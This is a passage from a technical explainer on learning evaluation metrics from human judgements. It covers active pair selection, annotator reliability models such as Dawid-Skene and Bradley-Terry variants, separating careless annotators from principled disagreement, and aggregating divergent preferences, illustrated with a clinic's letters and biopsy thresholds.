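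Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Attention that varies between pairs can produce cycles that no set of scores can represent. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small. Pooling different people and prompts could also have caused it, so this is weak evidence for the attention model.

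A simulation study also suggests that the best selection rule depends on the noise. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy-based selection recovered rankings best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, choosing comparisons to spread the estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, worked better.

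For the clinic, this favours pairs of letters with large differences that roughly cancel out, rather than pairs that are nearly identical. The clinic could also let staff answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues.

### When the wrong model picks the questions

As the previous section showed, when the Bradley–Terry model is false, the fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data, which an active learner controls. In an example from Xing, staff who read carefully would rank three letters A, B, C. In practice they notice some differences more easily than others, so they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority preference for each pair matches the careful ranking. But if the clinic asks about each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins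 128. When all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first.

If a learner asks about A and B three times as often as any other pair, perhaps because the two are close, the fit ranks A first. The extra questions happen to correct the ranking here, but they could distort it in other cases.

Adaptive selection can also make results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite earlier work in educational testing that found inflated reliability scores for this reason. Their own proof that the estimates converge requires the learner to pick a random pair some of the time. The clinic should also pick some pairs at random, and keep some of those out of the fitting so that it can test the metric on them.

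### Redundant batches

If the clinic selects ten pairs at once by their individual scores, it may get ten versions of the same question. In the two-weight example, ten pairs that differ in clarity by 2 units score 0.31 each, or 3.1 in total. Scored together, they get only log(1 + 10 × 0.36), or about 1.5, because each answer makes the next one less informative.

To avoid this, the learner can update Σ after adding each pair to the batch, before anyone has answered. It can do this because the formula uses the predicted p, not the actual answer. After eight clarity pairs, the length pair has the higher score, so the learner would choose it ninth. Smaller batches also help because the learner can correct its predictions more often. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and their D-optimal methods generally did better with smaller ones.

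### Reusing the data for another metric

Pairs that suit one purpose may be poor for another. DeltaQwen, which is in the table above but is not an active method, produced the best pairs for fine-tuning with DPO. For training a reward model, however, its pairs were much worse than random ones (0.100 against 0.278). Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because every pair came from the same two models.

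Active selection creates a similar risk for the clinic. The learner picks pairs that are informative given its current estimate of one group's weights, but another group with different weights might find many of those pairs obvious. If tone was not among the ten qualities, the learner did not select pairs for differences in tone, so the clinic may be unable to learn a weight for it later. A clinic that expects to reuse its comparisons should choose a larger share of them at random, or use a set of pairs fixed in advance that covers every quality it might want to study. It should also keep the full text of both letters so that it can measure new qualities later.

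## Telling careless annotators from annotators who disagree

Suppose 60% of the clinic's staff pick letter A over letter B. Perhaps everyone finds the choice hard and has a 60% chance of picking A. Or perhaps 60% of the staff value brevity and always pick A, while the rest value detail and always pick B. More answers or more careful reading will help if the staff are unsure, but more answers will not remove a split over what they value. In that case, the clinic has to decide whose standards count.

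If 60% of its staff pick A and 40% pick B, the clinic cannot tell from one round of answers whether everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, or whether each person has a fixed standard and 60% of them favor A. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if the clinic later asks each person again, unsure staff will repeat their own answer only 52% of the time, while staff with fixed standards will always repeat it. For a question with two possible answers, the rate at which people agree with themselves minus the rate at which they agree with each other is twice the variance, across people, in the chance of picking A. If the difference is zero, everyone has the same chance of picking A.

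A single round is more informative when the same people answer many of the same questions. The clinic might notice, for example, that the same four people always choose the longer letter. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses such patterns to split disagreement into item difficulty, each annotator's stable habits, and the tendency of particular annotators to side with each other. In its case study, the last two accounted for more of the disagreement than item difficulty did. Many datasets have too few overlapping answers for this analysis.

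First-round patterns can also mislead. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores were only weakly related. When two of them rescored 250 of the texts, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419). Someone who saw only the first round might have concluded that the two had incompatible standards.

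### The repeat-question test

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 people label 50 texts for each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and label them again two weeks later. They chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on. People disagreed with each other on 33.3% of labels and with their own earlier labels on 25.8%. Individual inconsistency alone could therefore produce about three quarters of the disagreement between people.

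They propose reading the two rates together:

| | Different people mostly agree | Different people often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person mostly repeats the answer** | Straightforward question | Different standards |
| **Same person often changes the answer** | Shared errors, or a change in values | Ambiguous question, or careless work |

Their attempt to validate this table failed. Two researchers labelled each text as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but they often disagreed, and the labels they settled on did not explain the agreement rates. The table is therefore useful only for forming hypotheses about a question, and its bottom right cell still doesn't separate hard questions from careless people.

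Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, find that people often answer inconsistently even when they are paying attention. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed every attention check. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved several trade-offs. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer were less consistent, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Some participants may have been working out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from choices alone why someone changed their mind.

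The clinic therefore also needs some easy questions. If a person changes her answers only on close pairs, the pairs are probably hard, but if she also changes them when one letter gives the wrong appointment date, she is probably not reading. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both kinds of check in a study where people rated how similar two AI responses were. It repeated some pairs in reverse order after a long delay, and added pairs of identical responses. Annotators were very consistent with themselves but agreed only modestly with each other about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's α of 0.329, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that they applied different standards.

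Reversing the order of the repeated pairs exposes anyone who always clicks on the left, because she will contradict herself on every one. With 20 repeated pairs, someone guessing at random has a 6% chance of matching her earlier answers 14 times or more, while someone who repeats 80% of her answers has a 91% chance. The test misses people who use a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer letter.

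Checking answers against an expert's is less useful on contested questions. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring letter A. They will agree 52% of the time, while a guesser will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so it would take thousands of checks to tell the careful annotator from the guesser. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares expert checks with self-consistency checks mathematically and finds that self-consistency is more informative over a wide range of conditions, especially when preferences are close to evenly split.

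### Reliability without an answer key

Repeating questions takes time, and many datasets contain no repeats. If several people have answered the same questions, the clinic can instead estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with one another.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label 1,000 letters as "ready" or "rewrite", and half the letters need rewriting. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 60%, but the clinic does not know this. If their mistakes are independent, the clinic should expect the results in the first two columns of this table.

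| Pattern | Letters | Letters on which the dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 440 | – |
| Ana dissents | 120 | 72 |
| Ben dissents | 140 | 32 |
| Carl dissents | 300 | 12 |

Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the letters, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. With independent mistakes, each of these numbers is the product of two people's values of 2p − 1, where p is a person's reliability. For Ana, therefore,

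(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. (The equation also allows −0.8, a problem that comes up again below.)

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of annotators and labels. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, in which π_r[c, o] is the chance that annotator r reports label o when the true label is c. A single reliability figure would hide the difference between strict and lenient annotators. Suppose a strict annotator approves only 60% of good letters but rejects 98% of bad ones. Her approval is strong evidence that a letter is good, because good letters get it 30 times as often as bad ones. Bad letters get her rejection only about 2.5 times as often as good ones, so it is much weaker evidence that a letter is bad.

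The true labels and the matrices are both unknown, so the learner estimates them in turn, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with the majority label for each letter.
2. Estimate each person's matrix by comparing her answers with the current labels. Also estimate μ_c, the share of letters with true label c.
3. Recalculate the probability that each letter i has true label c, which is proportional to μ_c multiplied by π_r[c, y_ir] for every annotator r who labelled it. Here y_ir is the label she gave.
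4. Return to step 2, counting a letter that has a 70% chance of being good as 0.7 of a good letter. Stop when the fit no longer improves.

In the example, with one reliability per person instead of a full matrix, the estimates change as follows.

| | Agreement with the majority label | After one full cycle | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Ben | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Carl | 70% | 63% | 60% |

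Measuring annotators by their agreement with the majority makes Ana and Ben look almost equally good and overrates Carl, because his own vote helps form the majority. The later cycles slowly correct both errors.

### How much each vote counts

When errors are equally likely in both directions, a person's vote has the log-odds weight log(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of answers that are right | Weight |
|---|---|
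| 99% | 4.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

To combine the votes, the learner adds the weights on each side. One person who is right 90% of the time, with a weight of 2.20, outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, because 5 × 0.405 is about 2.03. If all five disagree with her, she has only a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth such opponent would outweigh her. Similarly, Ana's 2.20 outweighs Ben's 1.39 and Carl's 0.41 together. When they both disagree with her, she is right 60% of the time (72 of 120 letters), so following the majority would be a mistake.

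The learner gives no weight to the votes of an annotator who guesses. If an annotator is wrong 90% of the time, perhaps because she has misread which button means "ready", the learner can reverse her answers, which are then as useful as Ana's.

These calculations give wrong results when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carl copy their labels from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ana 58% of the time. The same equation then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Carl and 58% for Ana, although she is still right 90% of the time. The clinic should look for pairs of annotators who agree suspiciously often before it fits any such model.

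### Reliability in comparisons

For comparisons, the counterpart of Dawid–Skene adds a reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that annotator s prefers letter w to letter l becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−β_s·(r_w − r_l)))

where r_w and r_l are the letters' scores, and β_s is her reliability, which multiplies the difference. If letter w leads by 2, someone with β_s = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, someone with 0.5 prefers it 73% of the time, and a guesser (β_s = 0) prefers it half the time. With β_s = −1, this falls to 12%. The multiplier resembles the attention parameter in Xing's model, but here it belongs to a person and stays the same for every pair.

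An older model, Crowd-BT, assumes instead that each person reverses a fixed share of their answers. Someone who reverses 10% is wrong at least 10% of the time, even on the clearest pairs, so the model suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong answer by accident. With a per-person multiplier on the score gap, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, which suits people who can see large differences but miss small ones.

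Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the scores and reliabilities together with an algorithm called BoRaEM. Its main steps are:

1. Give every annotator the same positive reliability, such as 0.8.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and estimate the scores.
3. Hold the scores fixed and update each person's reliability to β_s = Σdᵢ / (2Σκᵢdᵢ²). The sums cover her comparisons, and dᵢ is the lead of the letter she chose, which is negative if she chose the one with the lower score.
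4. Rescale the scores to a standard spread, adjust the reliabilities to match, and repeat.

The factor κᵢ equals tanh(ηᵢ/2)/(2ηᵢ), or 1/4 when ηᵢ is zero, where ηᵢ is the current value of β_s·dᵢ. It comes from replacing the logistic curve with a quadratic, so that each update can be solved directly. Rescaling is necessary because doubling every score and halving every reliability would leave the predictions unchanged.

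Suppose an annotator compares ten pairs in which one letter leads by 2, and picks the leading letter eight times. The dᵢ add up to 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12. If her reliability starts at 0.8, κᵢ is 0.2075 and the first update lowers her reliability to 12/(2 × 10 × 0.2075 × 4), or 0.72. Further updates bring it to 0.69, at which the model predicts eight correct answers out of ten. If she had picked the leading letter five times, the sum and her reliability would both be zero.

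The printed pseudocode starts all the scores at zero and updates the reliabilities before the scores. The first update would have no score differences to learn from, so the prior, which pulls reliabilities towards zero, would set them all to zero and leave the algorithm stuck. Updating the scores first avoids this.

The clinic wants ten weights instead of a separate score for each letter. Shejole and colleagues leave this extension to future work. A simple version would alternate between two logistic regressions. The first fits the weights, using each pair's measured differences multiplied by the annotator's reliability. The second fits each annotator's reliability, using each pair's score difference under those weights.

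### What reliability models gain in practice

Shejole and colleagues tested their algorithm on two public datasets with known answers, measuring accuracy as the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which person is older? | Which text is harder to read? |
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Workers | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
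| Accuracy, plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The improvement on FaceAge is tiny, probably because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with large age gaps. On Passage, modelling reliability improves results by up to two percentage points, and the older Crowd-BT does best.

The benefit was much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers to FaceAge. Some guessed, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of spammers rose to 44.4% of all workers, BoRaEM and two similar models stayed the most accurate, while plain Bradley–Terry got substantially worse. This is expected, because if 44.4% of people reverse their answers, they cancel out most of what the others contribute.

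But estimating reliability can make results worse when data are sparse. In simulations with 500 workers and no adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry did better when there were few comparisons. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, which is too few to judge anyone's reliability. A clinic with a small, trusted staff may do better without a reliability model.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar stress test with labels. Simulated annotators judged the outputs of six AI systems, and the paper compared three ways to turn the labels into a score for each system. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene each assigned one label per output. STABLEVAL fits the same kind of model as Dawid–Skene but keeps the probabilities, so an output with a 60% chance of being correct adds 0.6 to the system's total.

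| Adversarial annotators | Measure | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Mean squared score error (× 10⁻³) | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| 40% | Mean squared score error (× 10⁻³) | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| 0% | Ranking accuracy | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 40% | Ranking accuracy | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With majority vote, the typical score error rose from about 4.5 to 9.2 points on a 100-point scale, but the ranking hardly changed. For example, if 40% of annotators reverse every label, a system with 80% good outputs will get 56% favourable labels, and one with 60% will get 52%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the better system stays ahead. A clinic that only wants to pick the best letter-writing program may therefore tolerate many bad annotators if it has enough labels. But if it requires 75% of letters to be good, the same annotators would make it reject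 a program that meets the standard.

This protection disappears if the adversaries target one system. The systems also have to differ enough in quality. In a separate test with systems close in quality, majority vote had a ranking accuracy of 96.9%.

Dawid–Skene had the lowest score error in both rows, but Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL mainly to keep rankings stable when the set of annotators changes. It did so best on a dataset of chatbot answers with 65 annotators who often disagreed. On a medical dataset with only two annotators, its rankings were less stable than those from the other methods.

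### When a minority looks like noise

All these models assume that each question has one right answer, or that each letter has one true score. If some staff have different standards, the models will treat their disagreement as unreliability.

Suppose 80% of staff share one view of what makes a good letter and 20% hold another. The two groups give opposite answers to some questions, and nobody makes mistakes. A reliability model that has learned the majority's answers will rate a member of the minority as follows.

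| Questions that divide the groups | Her apparent reliability | Weight of her vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −1.39 |

If the groups disagree on half the questions, the learner can't distinguish her from someone guessing at random. If they disagree on 80%, it reverses her answers and counts them as support for the view she rejects.

The same thing happens with comparisons. If an annotator's weights are at right angles to the majority's, she disagrees with them on half of random pairs, and the best-fitting β_s is about zero.

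Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this problem with 150 annotators, split 80 to 20 into two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how many items the groups disagreed on and how often annotators answered at random. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models recovered the majority group's labels well, but did worse on the minority group's labels as the groups disagreed on more items.

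Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, allows each group a separate true label for every item and scores each annotator only against their own group's labels. It recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard model that assumes one true label per item. They warn that a standard model can make good annotators look bad when groups systematically disagree.

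NUTMEG requires each annotator's group membership and enough labels from each group. When the smaller group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. At 10%, it would have taken more than 15 labels per item. With five random labels per item, a group that size provides no label on 59% of items, so recruiting more people from that group would be more efficient than buying more labels at random.

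The groups also have to match how annotators actually disagree. On a real dataset, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on the resulting labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than models trained on standard labels, but they did not predict judgements of offensiveness significantly better.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates people's reliability in comparisons from the covariance between their answers. The original theory behind the method used the same calculation to detect a "cartel", a small group trying to push the result away from the truth. *Crowd-PrefRL* redefines a cartel as any minority whose answers consistently differ from the majority's. The calculation can find such a group but can't distinguish deliberate distortion from sincere disagreement, so someone still has to work out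 why its members differ from the majority.

The clinic can combine a reliability model with the earlier checks. This table shows what it would typically see on comparisons.

| Annotator | Repeats her answer when the order is reversed | Picks the better letter on easy pairs | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | About half the time | About half the time | Near zero |
| Always clicks on the left | Never | About half the time | Near zero |
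| Misread the instructions and picks the worse letter | Usually | Rarely | Negative |
| Reads carefully but has different standards | Usually | Usually | Anywhere from high to negative |

Neither the estimated reliability nor the repeated pairs would identify the careful reader on their own. The clinic should therefore check all three columns before removing anyone for low estimated reliability. If several careful readers have low estimates and agree with one another, the staff probably have more than one standard. The next section covers how to set a metric in that case.

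### Which way round is the metric?

The agreement rates between Ana, Ben and Carl fit reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, but they fit 10%, 20% and 40% equally well. If the second set is correct, every letter's true label is the opposite of what the clinic thinks. The comparison model has the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves β_s·(r_w − r_l) unchanged, so more answers of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity.

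The usual solution is to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong. Chhan and colleagues assume this explicitly and give 51% as an example of a large enough majority. Starting the learner from majority labels, or from a positive reliability for every annotator, normally has the same effect. If 60% of annotators misread the instructions and reverse every answer, the learner will give them high reliabilities and produce a reversed metric. If two groups with opposite standards are equally large, the learner may treat the standard of the group that answered more questions as correct.

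Shejole and colleagues report the same performance whether the reliabilities start at a positive value or at the equivalent negative one. According to their formulas, a negative start should reverse the ranking, so some other step must be correcting it. Anyone who adapts the method should check that the final metric does not rank items in reverse.

A few questions with known answers can show which direction of the metric is correct without relying on a majority of annotators. If the correctly oriented metric gets 90% of such questions right, choosing the direction that gets most of five questions right will give the wrong result less than 1% of the time. The questions need answers on which careful people would agree. For example, one letter in a pair could give the wrong appointment date. If it were merely shorter, staff who value detail would fail a test that only measures whether they share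 the majority's taste.

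## Setting one metric for people who disagree

Suppose the clinic has run these checks and found that its staff read carefully, answer consistently and still want different things. It can buy only one classifier and one letter-writing program, so it needs a single metric for each. (The next section covers keeping several.)

### The median of three thresholds

Three doctors have risk thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. They consider a missed cancer 9, 5.7 and 0.67 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. If the clinic shows each patient to one of them at random, the share of yes answers depends on the patient's risk.

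| Patient's risk | Doctors who would order a biopsy | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | 0 |
| 10% to 15% | The first | 1/3 |
| 15% to 60% | The first and second | 2/3 |
| 60% or more | All three | 1 |

A single doctor who picked one of the three thresholds at random before each patient would produce the same shares of yes answers. Robertson and colleagues prove that a random threshold can reproduce the shares for any group whose share of yes answers never falls as the risk rises. Plotted against risk, that share climbs from 0 to 1, so it is the cumulative distribution function of some random threshold. For example, the share of yes answers at a risk of 20% is the probability that the threshold is at or below 20%.

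Bisection moves to a lower risk when most answers are yes and to a higher one when most are no, so it ends where the share of yes answers crosses one half. This is the group's median threshold, 0.15. The clinic can also aim for another quantile. If bisection moves down whenever at least a quarter of the answers are yes, it ends at 0.10, the lowest risk at which at least a quarter of the doctors would order a biopsy.

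The same result applies to one doctor who makes random mistakes. If her threshold is 0.125 and a quarter of her answers are wrong, she behaves like someone whose threshold is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.125 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The median of these thresholds is still 0.125, but the mean is 0.31.

The doctors should answer equally often. If the third doctor answered half of the questions, the share of yes answers would be exactly 50% everywhere between 15% and 60%, and the answers would give bisection no basis for moving either way. An evenly split group causes the same problem. Robertson and colleagues report that their method may work poorly in ranges with few thresholds.

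### Median or mean

The mean of the three thresholds is 0.28, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Of the three classifiers in the first section, A is best for ratios below 2.8, and B is best for ratios between 2.8 and 16. The clinic would therefore buy A if it used the mean and B if it used the median.

Majority voting provides a strong argument for the median. Each doctor's score has a single peak, so in a vote between 0.15 and any other threshold, at least two of the three would choose 0.15. Doctors also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the third doctor claimed a threshold of 0.99, the median would stay at 0.15, but the mean would rise to 0.41.

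However, the median does not reflect how far the third doctor's threshold is from the others. The median would be the same if her threshold were 0.16. In a small panel, it also depends heavily on who is in the middle. If a colleague with a threshold of 0.50 replaced the second doctor, the median would jump from 0.15 to 0.50, while the mean would rise only from 0.28 to 0.40.

The mean uses everyone's threshold. But each doctor's answers reveal only the ratios between that doctor's costs, so the clinic has to decide how to put the doctors' costs on a common scale before averaging them.

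| What the clinic treats as equal for all three doctors | Threshold with the lowest average cost |
|---|---|
| The harm of a false alarm | 0.16 |
| The two harms added together | 0.28 |
| The harm of a missed cancer | 0.37 |

In the first row, the doctors' weights for a missed cancer are 9, 5.7 and 0.67, which average 5.1, so the threshold is 1/6.1, or about 0.16. The doctors' answers don't show which scale is right, but the median threshold is 0.15 on all of them.

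### Tests on simulated groups

Robertson and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups by drawing a new threshold for every question. With 30 answers per quantile, it approximately recovered the group's distribution of thresholds, and its error fell faster than that of a learner that only observed decisions. But there was little disagreement within the simulated groups. The paper's settings imply that their thresholds had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 to 0.06, far less than among the clinic's three doctors.

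Another simulation used experts with systematic errors, whose internal risk model had coefficients up to 20% too high or too low. The active method again learned faster, but it cannot correct for misperceived risks. If both coefficients are 20% too high, an expert who wants a threshold of 0.125 will start saying yes at a true risk of 0.165, so bisection will find 0.165 instead.

### How pooling can reverse the average

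Letters differ in many qualities, so the clinic can't order its staff's preferences along one scale and choose the median. The usual approach is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model to them.

Suppose 60% of staff prefer letter A by 2 units, and 40% prefer letter B by 10. The average lead is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so B is clearly better on average. But someone who prefers A by 2 picks it 88% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 10 almost never picks A. A therefore wins

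0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 53%

of the comparisons, and the fit puts A ahead by 0.11.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 5 units already chooses it almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit. That option wins at least 51% of comparisons, however strongly the other 30% dislike it.

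For linear metrics, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of individuals' weights, provided that the differences between options follow a normal distribution. Each person's weights are multiplied by the average of p(1 − p) over their answers, where p is the probability that they choose a given option. This multiplier is smaller for people with firm preferences. The paper concludes that, in the limit, those who care most have no influence on the fit, but the formula implies a milder effect. If each quality varies independently with a variance of 1 and one person's weights have length 1, someone with weights five times as large has about 1.8 times as much influence. Even an unlimited preference would give them only 1.9 times as much.

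This limit is defensible because the model does not distinguish consistency from strength of feeling. A person who prefers B "by 10" may just be very careful, in which case counting strong preferences in full would give careful people extra weight.

### What the pooled fit measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers an option to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case where each letter can have its own score and the learner has unlimited data. At the best fit, each letter's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a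 higher predicted win rate against the same mix of opponents, so scores and win rates put the letters in the same order.

The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable, so it sometimes chooses one that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about summaries of different lengths. The version below uses letters and three equally large groups of staff.

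| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from staff who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from staff who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from staff who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium letter has the lowest average score but wins the most comparisons, by a tiny margin. With enough data, the fit will rank it first. A clinic that sends everyone the same kind of letter might be quite happy with that result.

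A pooled fit also depends on which pairs people happen to compare, and this is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two options are equally common in the data and a third is rare. Increasing the third option's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, although nobody's preferences have changed. This can easily happen by accident if the letter-writing program produces several near-copies of one letter. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to letters with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two letters must be to count as close.

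Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear as an alternative. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. These were ordinary survey questions, so nobody was choosing an answer on behalf of a group, and the estimated values depend on the model used. Still, the results suggest that the problem also occurs outside invented examples.

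With a restricted metric, such as the clinic's ten weights, a fit to pooled comparisons can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe such cases. They can occur because the same few weights are used to score every pair, and the weights that best match the comparisons overall may still get one pair wrong.

### What anonymous answers cannot reveal

Perhaps a better method could recover the average from the same pooled data. Shirali and colleagues prove that none can if the clinic doesn't know who gave which answer. Consider two possible staffs:

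- In the first, 60% prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 10.
- In the second, everyone prefers A by 0.11.

A wins 53% of comparisons in both staffs. B is better on average for the first staff and A for the second, but nobody can tell the two cases apart from one anonymous answer per person, however many people answer.

Two answers from the same person distinguish these cases, as in the repeat-question test. If each person's two answers are independent, the first staff will repeat their choice 87% of the time and the second only 50%. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs to estimate how much people's leads vary, then correct the fit for this variation. In a small simulation, the standard method favoured a compromise between three groups, while the corrected one favoured the options with the highest average score. The correction is an approximation, and it worked better when they made it stronger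 than their theory prescribes.

More repeats can recover the average ranking properly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from a series for a person's lead:

lead = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

where p is the person's chance of picking A, and q = 1 − p. The chance of picking A k times in a row is pᵏ, so d answers are enough to estimate the first d terms. For someone who picks A in W of d answers, the estimate is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. Four choices of A out of five give 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. The clinic then averages these estimates over its staff.

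For the first staff in the example, the expected average favours A with up to seven answers per person. With eight it slightly favours B, and with ten the difference is clearer. In general, the number of answers needed per person grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average score that the clinic wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method, which estimates each person's lead by maximum likelihood within fixed limits and then averages the estimates, can need a number of answers proportional to 1/Δ².

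These results assume that each person's repeated answers are independent and that everyone has the same, known level of noise. Existing datasets may also have too few repeated answers per person. As Aiyer and Shao point out, the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Answers from every group also make it possible to recover the average lead. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and one person from each answers every question. Multiplying their probabilities shows that the log-odds of both choosing A rather than both choosing B equal the sum of the two groups' leads for A, which is twice the average. If one group prefers A by 2 and the other prefers B by 10, the log-odds are −8 and the average lead is −4.

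Unfortunately, this method uses only unanimous answers. In the example, the two groups agree on about 12% of questions, and both choose A on only one in 25,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no method that trains a language model directly on the answers can use the disagreements and still be guaranteed to find the average. This restriction doesn't apply if the clinic first learns a separate metric for each group and then averages them.

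In a language-model test with simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimous-answer method raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a fine-tuned model. The comparison was not fair in the number of answers collected, because the simulation kept drawing answers for each pair until all three groups agreed.

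The extra data is unnecessary if we assume that people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average. The majority then prefers the option with the higher average score in every pair. Aouad and colleagues therefore choose the metric that correctly predicts the most answers, without trying to match the percentage of people who prefer each option. Halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many answers.

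In a test of this method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's survey answers, the angle between the learned and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs that the two sets of weights ranked differently fell from about 12% to 8%. But the method would still choose A for the clinic's 60–40 staff, whose preferences are far from symmetric.

### When majorities go round in circles

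The clinic could stop trying to measure strength of preference and just follow the majority on each pair. Suppose three members of staff rank three letters as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Clear | Detailed |
| Ben | Clear | Detailed | Short |
| Carl | Detailed | Short | Clear |

Short beats clear by two votes to one, clear beats detailed, and detailed beats short. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Such a cycle can't occur with the doctors' thresholds, because each doctor's score has a single peak along one line.

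Cycles are one reason to expect no perfect rule. Arrow's theorem, as the *Glossary* of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarises it, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
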